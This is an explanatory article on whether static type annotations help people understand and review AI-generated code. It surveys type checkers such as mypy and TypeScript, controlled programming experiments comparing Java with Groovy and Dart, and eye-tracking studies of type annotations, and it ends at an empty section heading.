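# Static types for AI-generated code: do they help people understand it, and do they constrain what models write?

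## What static types check and what they tell a reader

Static typing finds errors in a computer program before anyone runs it. Each value in the program is labeled with the kind of thing it is (a whole number, a piece of text, a customer record), and a tool reads the code and reports operations that don't fit those labels. Java and C++ require static typing. It is optional in Python, where programmers can add types and run a separate checker, and JavaScript programmers can get it by writing in TypeScript, a version of the language with types added. Programmers have long argued over whether types are worth the effort, mostly thinking of the effort for the person writing the code. At some companies, language models now write most of the code, while people read it, approve it and are responsible for it when it breaks. Those companies have to decide again whether to require types and how much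 to trust code that has them.

In the simplest account, a *type* is a set of values. *Type system concepts*, a chapter of Python's typing specification, describes `bool` as the set containing True and False, and `str` as the set of all strings (pieces of text). Knowing a value's type tells a programmer which operations are safe. For example, a number can be subtracted from another number but not from a piece of text. A *dynamically typed* language such as Python checks this as each operation runs. In a *statically typed* language, a program called a *static type checker* first examines the code without executing it. Values have types in both kinds of language, but a dynamically typed language detects a type error only when the faulty line runs. If no test reaches that line, the error may first appear when a customer is using the program.

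### One function in three versions

Here is a short Python function with no types written in it. It takes a price in cents and a percentage, and returns the price after the discount. (The double slash is division that drops the remainder.)

```python
def discounted(price, percent):
    return price - price * percent // 100
```

`discounted(8000, 25)` returns 6000. Suppose a web form delivers the price as text, so the program calls `discounted("8000", 25)`. Python multiplies a string by a whole number by repeating it, so the multiplication succeeds and produces "8000" repeated 25 times. The program stops only at the next step, when it tries to divide that string.

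mypy, a type checker for Python, reports nothing about that call. By default it does not check functions that carry no types, and mypy's *Getting started* presents this as a feature, because a team can then run the tool on old code without drowning in errors. The second version adds *type annotations*, written statements of the type of each parameter and of the result:

```python
def discounted(price: int, percent: int) -> int:
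    return price - price * percent // 100
```

For the same faulty call, mypy now reports that argument 1 has type `str` but should have type `int`, without anyone having to run the program or think of a test. Mypy also checks the function's body against the annotations, so it would report an error if somebody changed the last line to return text. A program that the checker accepts is called *well-typed*.

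Programmers don't have to annotate everything, because *type inference* lets the checker work out some types itself. Given the line `i = 1`, for example, it infers that `i` is a whole number. Mypy infers nothing inside a function that has no annotations at all, according to its documentation page *Type inference and type annotations*. TypeScript does more with unannotated code. Its handbook page *The Basics* shows a greeting function with two unannotated parameters, and the compiler reports an error when a call supplies only one argument.

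Then there is the error that the checker cannot see:

```python
def discounted(price: int, percent: int) -> int:
    return price * percent // 100
```

This function returns the discount (2000) instead of the discounted price (6000). Both are whole numbers, so the code is well-typed but wrong. Researchers call the missing property *functional correctness* and usually measure it by running tests that represent the task. Whether the checker catches a mistake can also depend on which types the programmer declares. The call `discounted(25, 8000)` swaps the arguments and returns a price of minus 1,975 cents, but mypy accepts the call because both parameters are `int`. If the programmer had declared separate types for cents and percentages, the swap would be a type error. The checker also catches logic errors that happen to change a type. In an example from the TypeScript handbook, a coin-flipping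 function lacks the parentheses after `Math.random`, so it compares that function with a number instead of calling it.

The third version looks typed:

```python
from typing import Any

def discounted(price: Any, percent: int) -> int:
    return price - price * percent // 100
```

`Any` marks an unknown type, and mypy permits nearly every operation on such a value. The call with `"8000"` passes the check again, and the program fails at run time as the first version did. Worse, the signature still declares an `int` result, and code elsewhere will rely on that although mypy has not checked how the function computes it. mypy's *Dynamically typed code* calls `Any` a way to "locally disable type checking", but the effect often spreads, because whatever the program derives from an `Any` value is usually `Any` as well. In one of that page's examples, the programmer stores text in an `Any` variable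 and copies it into a variable that mypy treats as a number, and mypy then allows the program to add 1 to it.

`Any` is different from `object`, the Python type that contains every value. The checker allows any operation on a value typed `Any`, but on a value typed `object` it allows only the operations that every Python value supports. If the author had written `price: object`, mypy would have rejected the subtraction, and somebody would have had to specify what a price is.

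### Gradual typing, strictness and soundness

*Gradual typing* allows typed and untyped code in the same program, with a type like `Any` where the two meet. Annotated Python and TypeScript both work this way. The Python specification sets out the gradual guarantee as a guideline, not a strict requirement, for such systems: removing annotations from a program should not produce new type errors. This helps teams convert old code one file at a time, but it also means that a clean report from the checker is easiest to get on code with no types. The report is therefore of little use until the reader knows how much of the code the checker examined.

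Part of that depends on the checker's settings. *Strict checking* is the common name for options that forbid gaps that looser settings allow. For instance, mypy's strict mode reports any function without annotations. TypeScript's strict option reports parameters that would silently become `any` (the TypeScript spelling), and it requires the programmer to handle values that may be missing. TypeScript 6.0 turns this option on by default, according to Socket, a software-security company. The TypeScript handbook's description of looser checking as the default is out of date.

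Even strict checking has gaps, and programmers create some of them on purpose. An *escape hatch* is any construct that makes the checker accept code it has not verified: `Any`, a cast (an assertion that a value has a certain type), a non-null assertion (a claim that a value is not missing), or a comment that suppresses an error. People use escape hatches for good reasons, such as working with a library that has no types. Coding agents use them too, and Lee, Hassan and Hindle (2026) found in *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* that agents add `any` more often than people do.

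Other gaps in checking are part of the language. A type system is *sound* if a program that the checker accepts never produces a run-time value that contradicts its static type. TypeScript's type system is not sound, and TypeScript's *Type Compatibility* acknowledges that it permits some operations whose safety nobody can know in advance. Effective TypeScript's *The Seven Sources of Unsoundness in TypeScript* (2021) gives a short example. Reading the fourth element of a list of three numbers produces `undefined`, JavaScript's marker for an absent value, but the compiler gives the result the type `number`. mypy's documentation makes a stronger claim for its strict mode, under which a type error at run time should "basically never" occur without a warning. This holds only if nobody circumvents the checker.

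### Four things that "having types" can mean

When programmers say that a codebase has types, they may mean the type names written in the code, the automatic check, the help an editor gives, or a restriction on whoever writes the next line. These often occur together but can be separated, so the results of an experiment on one may not apply to the others.

An annotation such as `price: int` informs a reader as a comment does, whether or not anyone runs a checker. Without a checker, it can also go stale as a comment can. *Do Developers Read Type Information?* (Flint, Dyer and Sharif, 2026) notes that earlier studies found annotations helpful even without static checking. The usual explanation, it notes, is that annotations serve as documentation by recording, at the point of use, what the author expected. How much an annotation records depends on the type's name. A reader who sees `int` has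 to guess whether the price is in dollars or cents, which a type called `Cents` would make clear.

Automatic checking doesn't need most of those names. A compiler with good inference may verify a long function that shows only its parameter types, and the reader benefits from the check without seeing the other types. Conversely, a Python file may have annotations on every line in a project where nobody has ever installed mypy. The Python interpreter runs the file whether or not the annotations have been checked.

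The analysis that checks types also supports editor features. An editor that knows a variable's type can list the operations available on it as the programmer writes (completion), show an inferred type when the pointer rests on a name, and jump to the name's definition. These features help people navigate unfamiliar code, but they complicate experiments, since either types or completion could explain why a group with both outperforms a group with neither. Fischer and Hanenberg tried to separate the two effects in an experiment comparing TypeScript with JavaScript and, according to a literature review by Flint and her colleagues, found an effect of static typing even without completion. A reviewer reading a proposed change in a web browser may have none of these features, and then sees only the types written in the code.

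Types can also restrict the author. Once a team has fixed the signature of `discounted`, many possible function bodies fail the type check, whether a person or a model writes them. In Python and TypeScript, this constrains the author only if the team makes a failed check block the change. Python runs programs that mypy rejects, and the TypeScript compiler can report an error and still produce runnable JavaScript unless the project sets an option to prevent this.

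### When a model writes the code

A language model writes code one *token* (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time. It computes how probable each possible next token is given all the text so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. Normally no type checker is involved, but *type-constrained decoding* adds one to reject tokens that cannot lead to a well-typed program. A *coding agent* runs the model in a loop with tools, so the model can edit a file, run the compiler, receive the error messages as text and use them to write its next edit.

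Companies that build these systems report that they now rely on them heavily. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude, its own model, wrote more than 80% of its merged code as of May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Pichai (2026) wrote in *Cloud Next '26* in April that AI generates 75% of new code at Google, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approve it. He did not say how this was counted. Both figures are self-reported by firms that sell these tools, and they measure different things, so they are not comparable. They show only that most new code at two large software developers comes from a model.

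The volume of code has grown along with AI's share of it. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, and says human review has become a bottleneck. So people are approving more code that they did not write.

The TypeScript handbook lists the questions a JavaScript programmer has about a value (can the program call it, does it have this property, what does it return) and observes that programmers usually keep the answers in their heads while they write. When a model writes the code, nobody on the team may ever have known the answers, and type annotations are one place a reviewer can look for them. mypy's documentation suggests that it may be convenient to prototype without types and add them once the code is stable. That is sensible advice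 when annotating takes a person hours, but there is less reason to wait when a model can do it by generating some extra tokens.

Both changes are reasons to ask for types, but neither shows that the types will be good. In the faulty `discounted` above, the annotations agree with the body, and the customer still pays 2000 cents for something that should cost 6000. If one model wrote both, the checker has confirmed only that the model was consistent. An annotation that a person wrote before the model began is a requirement, though it specifies little. If the model wrote the annotation along with the code, the reviewer has to verify it too, though it is short and in a predictable place.

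## Whether types help people program against unfamiliar code

Programmers who change code that a model wrote are usually new to it. They must find out which classes it contains (a *class* defines one kind of object, such as a customer or a delivery), what each function expects, and how the parts fit together. Researchers studied people in this position well before models wrote much code. Most of the controlled experiments come from Stefan Hanenberg of the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany and his co-authors, who published the first in 2010. They typically gave people an unfamiliar *API* (application programming interface, the classes and functions that software offers to other code) and a task that required it, then timed each person until the solution passed a set of tests. Types usually saved time when people had to work out which classes to use, and saved much more when they had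 to fix a type error. Types made no clear difference to fixing other errors, and on some tasks people worked faster without them.

### Early results in both directions

Hanenberg found no advantage from static types in his first experiment. He created a programming language for it, Purity, so that no participant would have used the language before. Its two versions differed only in whether they had static or dynamic types. As Treude (2012) recounts in *An Experiment About Static and Dynamic Type Systems*, Hanenberg divided 49 students into two groups and taught each group one version, which took 16 hours for the dynamic version and 18 for the static one. Everyone then had 27 hours to write a scanner, which splits text into words and symbols, and a parser, which checks whether those pieces follow the rules of a grammar.

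The students with dynamic types got a basic scanner working significantly faster. (A difference is statistically significant if it would rarely arise by chance alone, usually with a probability, written *p*, below .05.) Hanenberg then ran 400 test inputs through the parsers and found no significant difference in quality. The experiment did not show why the students with dynamic types got the scanner working sooner. One possible reason is that the students were building something new from a specification, so they had less need to find out what somebody else's code expected.

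In *Static Type Systems (Sometimes) have a Positive Impact on the Usability*, Mayer, Hanenberg and colleagues studied how people work with code they had not written. Their 27 participants did five tasks with an API that came with no comments, examples or manual, only its source code. Each person did the tasks once in Java and once in Groovy, a close relative of Java in which programmers can leave out the types. The researchers avoided Groovy's other features so that it served as Java without types. Participants were faster with types on three tasks and slower on two, although the researchers had expected that types would at least do no harm.

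One clear drawback of static types is that programmers sometimes have to write a cast because the checker can't verify that an operation is safe. In another experiment from the group, summarized by Mayer and colleagues, Stuchlik and Hanenberg found that casts slowed people down on trivial tasks, but found no significant difference once the code was longer than eleven lines.

### Nine tasks in Java and Groovy

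Kleinschmager, Hanenberg and colleagues (2012) asked a broader question in *Do Static Type Systems Improve the Maintainability of Software Systems?* The journal version, *An empirical study on the impact of static typing on software maintainability* (Hanenberg, Kleinschmager and colleagues, 2013), gives the tasks and times in detail. The researchers recruited 36 people, 30 of them students, and 33 finished. Each person did nine tasks in both Groovy and Java. One group did all nine in Groovy first, and the other did all nine in Java first.

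Doing the same task twice gives people practice, so the researchers tried to disguise the repetition. They took a video game of about 1,300 lines and made a second program with the same structure but different names, so that it looked like an email client. The game was in Groovy and the email client was in Java.

Five of the tasks required people to find the right classes, between two and twelve of them, and connect their objects correctly. Two more required them to fix a type error. The last two involved a *semantic error*, a mistake in what the program does that leaves the types consistent, like the `discounted` function that returned the discount instead of the price.

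| Task | Mean time in Java (seconds) | Mean time in Groovy (seconds) | Significantly faster language, Groovy-first group | Significantly faster language, Java-first group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find 2 classes | 535 | 818 | Java | neither |
| Find 4 classes | 781 | 669 | Java | Groovy |
| Find 6 classes | 813 | 1,182 | Java | neither |
| Find 8 classes | 827 | 1,026 | Java | neither |
| Find 12 classes | 691 | 1,112 | Java | Java |
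| Fix type error 1 | 236 | 928 | Java | Java |
| Fix type error 2 | 147 | 849 | Java | Java |
| Fix semantic error 1 | 1,111 | 814 | Java | Groovy |
| Fix semantic error 2 | 507 | 429 | Java | Groovy |

The differences were largest for the two type errors. People took about four times as long in Groovy as in Java on the first, and nearly six times as long on the second. In the first, the program stored a game object where it should have stored text, and failed only later, when it tried to join that value to other text. In the second, a line passed two arguments in the wrong order. (Unlike the two arguments of `discounted`, these had different types.) The Java compiler reported these errors, while people using Groovy saw a failing test and had to work backwards from it to the faulty line.

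A compiler couldn't help with the semantic errors. In one, moving the cursor past the end of an email should have loaded the next message, but the program sent the cursor back to the start of the current one. The two commands had compatible types, so the compiler would accept either. The other semantic error was a missing function call.

The last two columns of the table matter because practice alone would make each group faster in whichever language it used second. This happened with both semantic errors and the four-class task, so the experiment can't separate a small effect of types from the effect of practice there. For the tasks with two, six and eight classes, the Groovy-first group was faster in Java and the Java-first group showed no significant difference. Hanenberg and colleagues conclude that types helped on these tasks, since something must have offset the practice the Java-first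 group had before using Groovy. The argument is reasonable, but failing to find a difference is weak evidence that two effects cancelled. The evidence is stronger for the twelve-class task and the two type errors, where Java was faster in either order.

The researchers also compared the two groups on their first pass through the tasks, before anyone had practice. Averaged over all nine tasks, the choice of language made no significant difference (p > .76). That comparison is between different people, whose speeds vary widely, and it combines tasks where types helped with tasks where they didn't. In the same analysis, there was strong evidence that the effect of the language depended on the task (p < .001), so the average means little. Whether types save a team time therefore depends on what its programmers spend their time doing.

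The number of unfamiliar classes doesn't by itself explain when types help, since they helped clearly with two classes and not with four. Hanenberg and colleagues suggest that the four-class task was easier than it looked, because two of its classes were very similar and the Groovy version had functions called `setStart` and `setGoal`, which hinted at the classes to use. This points to a weakness in the disguise, because the email client was always in Java and the game always in Groovy, so the two versions differed in names as well as types.

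### Types with and without documentation

Participants in these experiments had no documentation, which made types more valuable than they might otherwise be. A manual that explains what to pass to each function might make the types unnecessary. Endrikat, Hanenberg and colleagues (2014) tested this in *How Do API Documentation and Static Typing Affect API Usability?*, using Dart, a language with optional types. They randomly assigned 25 students to four groups, one for each combination of static or dynamic types with or without documentation.

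Each student did one long task, so practice could not affect the comparison. The task was to arrange delivery of a kitchen to a customer from the nearest store, using the carrier nearest to that store. It needed no loops or conditions. The difficulty was finding the right objects in about 2,000 lines of unfamiliar code and connecting them. The documentation was six short text files with explanations and code examples. Some of them were irrelevant to the task, and none of the examples matched it exactly.

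| | With documentation | Without documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Static types | 3,860 seconds (7 students) | 7,052 seconds (6 students) |
| Dynamic types | 8,194 seconds (6 students) | 8,783 seconds (6 students) |

On a task that took roughly two hours on average, types saved students with documentation an average of 72 minutes and those without it 29 minutes, or about 51 minutes when the two are averaged. A difference this large would be unlikely if types had no effect (p = .007), but its size is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 15 minutes, which would still be useful, to 89 minutes, which would be very large.

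Documentation had a less certain effect on the total time (p = .075), with an interval from about 7 minutes lost to 75 minutes saved. Students with documentation spent somewhere between 12 and 22 minutes reading it. When Endrikat and colleagues subtracted that reading time, the remaining time was significantly shorter with documentation (p = .008), and types still helped (p = .018).

The paper also concludes that documentation strengthens the benefit of types. Types saved 72 minutes with documentation and 29 without, a difference of 43 minutes. This *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other, was not statistically significant (p = .211). If documentation made no difference to the benefit of types, a gap at least this large would still turn up in about one experiment in five.

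The 95% interval for the 43 minutes is about minus 27 to plus 113 minutes, calculated from the published means and standard deviations (a measure of how much the students in each group varied). Documentation could therefore have made types much more useful or somewhat less useful, and six or seven people in each group are too few to show which.

Some details of the data weaken the claim further. Three students, all without documentation, ran out of time, and Endrikat and colleagues recorded each as finishing at 11,460 seconds. One had static types and two had dynamic types. If each had needed another hour, the mean without documentation would have risen by 10 minutes for the static group and 20 for the dynamic group. Types would then have saved 39 minutes without documentation instead of 29, and the difference between the savings with and without documentation would have fallen from 43 minutes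 to 33. Using medians instead of means reduces the difference to 23 minutes. Leaving out time spent reading documentation reduces the original 43-minute difference to 29 minutes, and the interaction is then even further from significance (p = .426).

The experiment answers the original objection, at least for this task, because documentation did not make types redundant. Five of the seven students with both types and documentation finished sooner than the fastest student with documentation but no types.

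### Normal editors and sensible names

Hanenberg's group mostly gave participants a simple text editor that colored the code, listed the files and ran the tests. This prevented better tools from giving one language an advantage, but few professionals work in such a simple editor. In the nine-task experiment, the researchers also removed hints about types from variable and parameter names. A programmer working without types might normally call a parameter `contact`, which gives the next reader much of the information a type would.

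Petersen, Hanenberg and Robbes (2014) restored the aids missing from the earlier experiment in *An Empirical Comparison of Static and Dynamic Type Systems on API Usage*. Participants used Eclipse, with code completion and quick navigation. The API was documented in the way Java programmers are used to, and parameter names could include a type's name where that seemed natural. Both tasks involved finding and connecting classes, and one was the largest such task from the earlier experiment. People were still faster in Java, and the researchers describe the difference as quite large.

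Petersen and colleagues acknowledge, though, that Eclipse's code completion was relatively weak for Groovy because the tool hardly inferred any types. Part of Java's advantage may therefore have come from the editor. This hardly matters to a team choosing a language, since it gets the types and the better completion together, but the result doesn't show how useful types are to someone who has no completion.

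The comparison of TypeScript with JavaScript mentioned earlier, *An Empirical Investigation of the Effects of Type Systems and Code Completion* (Fischer and Hanenberg, 2015), separated the effect of types from that of code completion. Participants worked in Microsoft's Visual Studio, some with completion and some without. TypeScript had a large effect, while completion had a marginal one that did not quite reach significance. This is some of the most relevant evidence for a team deciding whether to write in TypeScript, and it suggests that types help people in some way other than through the editor's suggestions.

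### Why types might save time

The delivery task shows how types could help. The students had to fill in a function that began like this:

```dart
void task(Connections datalinks,
          PersonalIdentification customer,
          KitchenKey kitchen)
```

A student who reads this can open the file that defines `Connections` and see what it offers. Without types, the same line reads `task(datalinks, customer, kitchen)`, and the student has to work out what `datalinks` is from other code that uses something similar. The same problem comes up with each function in the API. Setting the destination of a delivery requires a `Contact` object that includes a person, rather than the address a programmer might expect. Programmers can see this in the declared type. Without it, they must read the body of the function, or guess and see whether the tests fail.

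If this is right, people with types should spend less time moving between files. That matters because developers in a study by Ko and others, cited by Hanenberg and colleagues, spent 35% of their time on the mechanics of moving between relevant pieces of code. In Hanenberg and colleagues' own nine-task experiment, people without types tended to switch files more often. Recordings from the undocumented-API experiment showed a similar pattern on the harder tasks. On simpler tasks, people with types seemed to explore the code more systematically, which took longer and would explain why types sometimes slowed them down.

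The delivery experiment provides weaker support. Students with both types and documentation switched files 314 times on average, while the other three groups averaged between 615 and 647. Among students without documentation, those with types switched almost as often as those without (617 and 647 times), although they finished 29 minutes sooner on average. The overall effect of types on switching was not statistically significant (p = .067), and the evidence for it was weaker still when Endrikat and colleagues excluded switches to the documentation files (p = .143).

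Another problem is that people who take longer over a task switch files more. Dividing each group's average number of switches by its average time gives about 4.4 to 5.3 switches a minute across all four groups, and the groups with types didn't have the lowest rates. The number of switches therefore can't show whether types spared people some searching or people with types finished sooner for another reason and so stopped switching. Endrikat and colleagues rightly call their analysis of the recordings a set of possible clues.

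The automatic check may also explain part of the benefit. The compiler flags a wrong guess before the programmer runs any tests, and in the delivery experiment students without types ran the tests more often. Comparing Java with Groovy doesn't separate the check from the written type names, because the people using Java had both. Spiza and Hanenberg tried type names with no checking and, according to Petersen and colleagues, found that the names alone helped, although a wrong name slowed people down. In an earlier experiment, Prechelt and Tichy gave everyone the annotations and varied only the check, which helped on one of two tasks. Both the names and the check probably contribute, but nobody in this line of work has measured how much each one does.

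### How far the results carry

Nearly all the participants were students. Endrikat and colleagues cite research suggesting that students may be a fair substitute for professionals in some tasks, but warn that people with long experience of a dynamic language may need types less than their students did. Experienced programmers have naming conventions and habits for finding their way around untyped code, and none of these experiments tested how much those would make up for the lack of types.

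The tasks were also narrow. The researchers chose problems with no loops or conditions so that differences between individuals wouldn't obscure the results, and the largest solutions in the nine-task experiment took no more than about 15 lines. They picked the delivery task partly because earlier experiments had shown that static types help with that kind of work. That made sense for testing whether documentation would remove a known benefit, but it means the 51-minute saving isn't an estimate of what types save in programming generally. Real maintenance includes a lot of reasoning about what the program should do, which is closer to fixing semantic errors, where types made no measurable difference.

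Small samples are a problem in all of these experiments. With about six people in a group, one unusually fast or slow student can move the average by several minutes. In the delivery experiment, one of the six students who had types but no documentation finished in 40 minutes, and another was still working after more than three hours. The direction of the effect on finding classes is more believable than any individual number, because it recurred in Java, Dart and TypeScript, with different tasks and editors.

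However, those repetitions are not independent. Hanenberg is an author of nearly every experiment described here, and the same kinds of task, participants and measurements recur. An unnoticed flaw in how the group designs tasks would therefore affect the whole series, though there is little reason to suspect the group of looking for one answer, since it has published results that go against types, including its first. Evidence from other researchers, which Hanenberg and colleagues review in their journal article, is sparse and mixed. Gannon found in 1977 that programmers produced more reliable programs with a statically typed language than with an untyped one. Daly and others watched four programmers use a version of Ruby with added type checking, judged only 13.4% of its error messages informative, and could not show a benefit. Prechelt compared programs in seven languages and found that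 those in dynamic scripting languages took at most half as long to write, but some of the programmers reported their own times, and the languages differed in much more than their types.

The participants in these experiments searched for the right class by hand, and much of the time that types saved them was time spent searching. This is the largest difference from the work of teams that use coding agents, where a developer can ask a model which object a function expects or have an agent write the call. The measured saving applies most directly when a person still has to write or repair the code, for example because the agent has failed or nobody trusts its account of how the program works. The researchers also made sure that the types were correct, except in the experiment on wrong names, but a developer who inherits types from a model doesn't have that assurance.

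## Whether types help people read and review code

Reviewing code differs from the programming in those experiments because a reviewer may write nothing and never run the program. On most teams, a proposed change arrives as a *pull request*, which a reviewer reads before deciding whether to merge it into the shared code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 software practitioners about how they make this decision. For pull requests written by AI, 55.2% considered their own reasoning through critical cases enough evidence to approve, compared with 28.5% for pull requests written by people. Reviewers may also have less attention to give each line. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source projects from 224 organizations, human reviewers have left fewer comments per changed line as signs of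 AI authorship have increased.

To test whether type annotations make code easier to reason about, two experiments published in April 2026 recorded where people looked as they read code with and without them. Neither found that annotations improved understanding, although most participants in both thought they helped.

### Short Python functions

Alznauer, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Insights into the Effects of Type Annotations and Identifier Naming*, recruited 40 computer science students at Saarland University in Germany and excluded five who failed more than half of the tasks. The students read 20 short Python functions, each in four versions, with or without type annotations and with meaningful or meaningless variable names. Each student read every function once, with or without annotations as chosen at random, and saw only one kind of name throughout.

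One of the functions performs a binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part that could contain it. With annotations and meaningful names, it begins like this:

```python
def compute(array: list[int], key: int) -> int:
    index1: int = 0
    index2: int = len(array) - 1
```

The version with neither type annotations nor meaningful names begins with `def compute(abcde, fgh):`. The researchers called every function `compute` and removed all comments, so that students had to work out each one's purpose from the code. Students studied each function for as long as they liked, then saw an input and chose its output from four options.

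They spent an average of 67.2 seconds reading a function with annotations and 61.0 seconds reading one without. Alznauer and colleagues found no significant effect of annotations (p = .43) when they fitted a mixed model, which can allow for some people being consistently slower than others. In the same model, meaningful names did save time (p = .007). The paper still concludes that annotations slightly slow people down, based on a simpler comparison that gave a significant difference (p = .02) but treated every reading as if it came from a different person.

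Students chose the right output for 84% of the annotated functions and 88% of the unannotated ones, which was not a significant difference (p = .23). The experiment had 497 readings with usable recordings. Treating these as independent, rough 95% intervals calculated from the published totals range from no difference in speed to 13 seconds slower with annotations, and from 10 percentage points less accurate to 2 points more accurate. These intervals make a large benefit unlikely on code like this.

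The analysis found no sign that annotations help more when names are uninformative (p = .67), but this result is hard to check because the paper's figures for the four combinations of annotations and names don't add up to its totals.

In the eye-tracking data, a substantial share of the students' *fixations*, moments when the eye rests on one point, fell on annotations, though the share varied a lot between functions and between people. Alznauer and colleagues had expected annotations to let people read straight through with less backtracking, but only two of their eight measures of eye movement and reading order changed significantly. They point out that annotations add text to read, and that reading time grew by less than the amount of text did.

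### Longer TypeScript files

The TypeScript experiment by Flint and colleagues used more realistic code, most of which came from public projects and kept its original names. The researchers made two versions of each file, one with type annotations everywhere TypeScript allows them and one with none. They recruited 26 people, mostly undergraduates, and had usable recordings for 22. Each person summarized four files of 39 to 95 lines and looked for a bug in four others of 51 to 594 lines.

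People looked at the lines containing declarations or annotations about as much in both versions. The difference came closest to statistical significance in the summarizing tasks (p = .07). Participants seldom returned to those lines, and how often they did depended mainly on which file they were reading. Flint and colleagues also tested participants' working memory, since types might mean readers don't have to remember what each variable contains, but found no clear relationship between memory and time spent on those lines.

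People may still have read the types. The researchers counted fixations on whole lines, and a line such as `let total: number = 0` is still a declaration without `: number`. Reading the type along with the rest of the line would barely change the count. Alznauer and colleagues counted fixations on the annotations themselves, but they included any within 100 pixels to either side, so some were probably on neighboring code. Because the two experiments counted different things, they may not disagree about whether people read types.

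Annotations made no difference to the summaries, since people described the code correctly in 28 of 44 attempts with them and 28 of 44 without. With so few attempts, though, the 95% interval extends about 20 percentage points in either direction, so a useful benefit could have gone unnoticed. The results for finding bugs are harder to interpret:

| File with the bug | Correct line, with annotations | Correct line, without | Correct cause, with annotations | Correct cause, without |
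|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search tree (212 lines) | 0 of 5 | 1 of 17 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 17 |
| Hash table (51 lines) | 8 of 12 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Debugger (594 lines) | 0 of 17 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 17 | 0 of 5 |
| Word counter (88 lines) | 1 of 10 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 12 |

Almost nobody solved the search tree or the debugger. When a task is this hard, people fail with or without an aid to reading, so the results can't show whether the aid helps (a *floor effect*). The groups for those two files were also very uneven, with five people reading one version and 17 the other.

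The uneven split between groups is especially unfortunate for the debugger, because its bug was about types. Two of its variables could be missing a value, and the code didn't allow for that. Three of the 17 people with annotations explained this correctly, and none of the five without them did. But even if everyone had a 3-in-17 chance of success with or without annotations, a group of five would all fail more than a third of the time. Overall, people found the right line slightly more often without annotations (12 times out of 44, compared with 9 with them), and the number of correct explanations was almost the same (15 without and 16 with).

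How researchers test understanding also affects how much a null result means. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) had five senior software engineers agree on a ranking of eight pieces of code by how hard they were to understand, then tried 14 common measures of understanding on 44 students. The time students took to answer questions about a program's output for a given input matched the engineers' ranking best, while written summaries and difficulty ratings matched it only weakly. The Python experiment used reading times, which are close to the best of these measures, whereas half of the TypeScript tasks relied on written summaries. That is another reason to give the Python result more weight, although eight pieces of code are a small basis for choosing a measure.

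### Why people value annotations anyway

Alznauer and colleagues asked participants after the experiment whether annotations had been helpful. For the functions in the experiment, 85% said yes, and for programming in general, 91% did. Flint and colleagues got similar answers, with 23 people finding annotations helpful for understanding code and 21 preferring to use them. Their paper doesn't give the number of people who answered, and 23 is more than the 22 participants whose data they analyzed.

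The participants in the Python experiment may be right that annotations help in their ordinary work, even if annotations did nothing for them there. They said that annotations help when code is complex, unfamiliar or written by somebody else, or when a type isn't obvious, and a short function that sorts a list meets few of those conditions.

It is harder to explain why 85% found annotations helpful for the functions they had just read, because the same people didn't rate the annotated functions as significantly easier (p = .86). They reported a benefit only when asked about annotations directly.

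Annotations may have made them feel more certain. A reader who has worked out that `index1` is a whole number is reassured to see `int` beside it, even though the annotation adds no information. Alznauer and colleagues suggest an effect like this, but they didn't measure confidence. Extra certainty without extra accuracy could make reviews worse, because a reviewer who feels sure of a faulty change may stop checking it.

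Programmers who have often heard that types make code clearer could also rate annotated code as clearer because they expect it to be. In *The Mind Is a Powerful Place*, a randomized double-blind experiment from 2020, developers saw a score that supposedly measured how understandable a piece of code was. The score had a large effect on their own ratings of the code, but no significant effect on how quickly or correctly they answered questions about it. *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (2022) found that changing only the task description also shifted people's ratings.

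People do have some ability to judge their own understanding, however. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), an experiment with coding agents and chatbots, participants' ratings of how well they understood their code correlated with their scores on a test of it. Judging whether type annotations helped is harder, because participants would have to know how the same function would have read without them. Nobody in the Python experiment saw the same function both with and without annotations.

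*Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility* (Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 54 studies comparing different ways of writing code and found that 30 asked for participants' opinions, including nine that measured nothing else. If developers say in a survey that typed code is easier to read, that is good evidence that they like it, but not that they would catch more mistakes in it.

### Why types helped more in programming experiments

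These results seem to conflict with the experiments in which types saved programmers a lot of time on unfamiliar APIs. According to Alznauer and colleagues, static types helped even on half of the programming tasks that Okon and Hanenberg designed to favor dynamic typing. The most likely explanation is that the annotations in the two kinds of experiment gave people different amounts of information.

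In the kitchen-delivery task, the type `Connections` pointed students to a class defined in another file. In the binary search, the annotation in `index1: int = 0` repeats what the zero shows. Three of that function's six annotations are on local variables like this one, whose types a checker could infer. The researchers had to keep the functions short enough to fit on one screen, and they used only simple types: numbers, text, true-or-false values and lists of these. Participants rated about 70% of the functions easy or very easy. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about larger types such as `Customer`, or about requiring types on function signatures but not on local variables.

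The tasks also differed. Readers in the eye-tracking experiments had to work out a function's output, which means following its logic. Fixing the semantic errors in Java and Groovy was similar, and types made no clear difference there either. The eye-tracking readers also had no wrong guesses about classes to correct, and the experiments tested only the written annotations, without type checking.

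The TypeScript experiment complicates this explanation. Its files were longer, used outside libraries and had more informative types, so annotations should have helped more there if short functions and simple types were the only problem. Perhaps they did help more, but the experiment was too small or its bugs too hard to show it. However, each task still involved a single file, whereas programmers in the API experiments had to search through many. Whether the reader needs information from another file may matter more than the length of the code, but no experiment has varied this while keeping everything else the same.

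If it is correct, the value of an annotation depends on the rest of its line. Suppose a pull request adds one of these two lines to a shop's program:

```python
rate = customer.discount_rate
rate: Percent = customer.discount_rate
```

A web page showing only the changed code omits the definition of `customer`, so a reviewer who sees the first line can't tell whether a 25% rate is stored as 25 or 0.25. The reviewer can tell from the second line, provided that `Percent` has a clear meaning in that project. Its annotation has the same form as the redundant one on `index1`, but it gives information that the reviewer would otherwise have to find in another file.

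### The missing review trial

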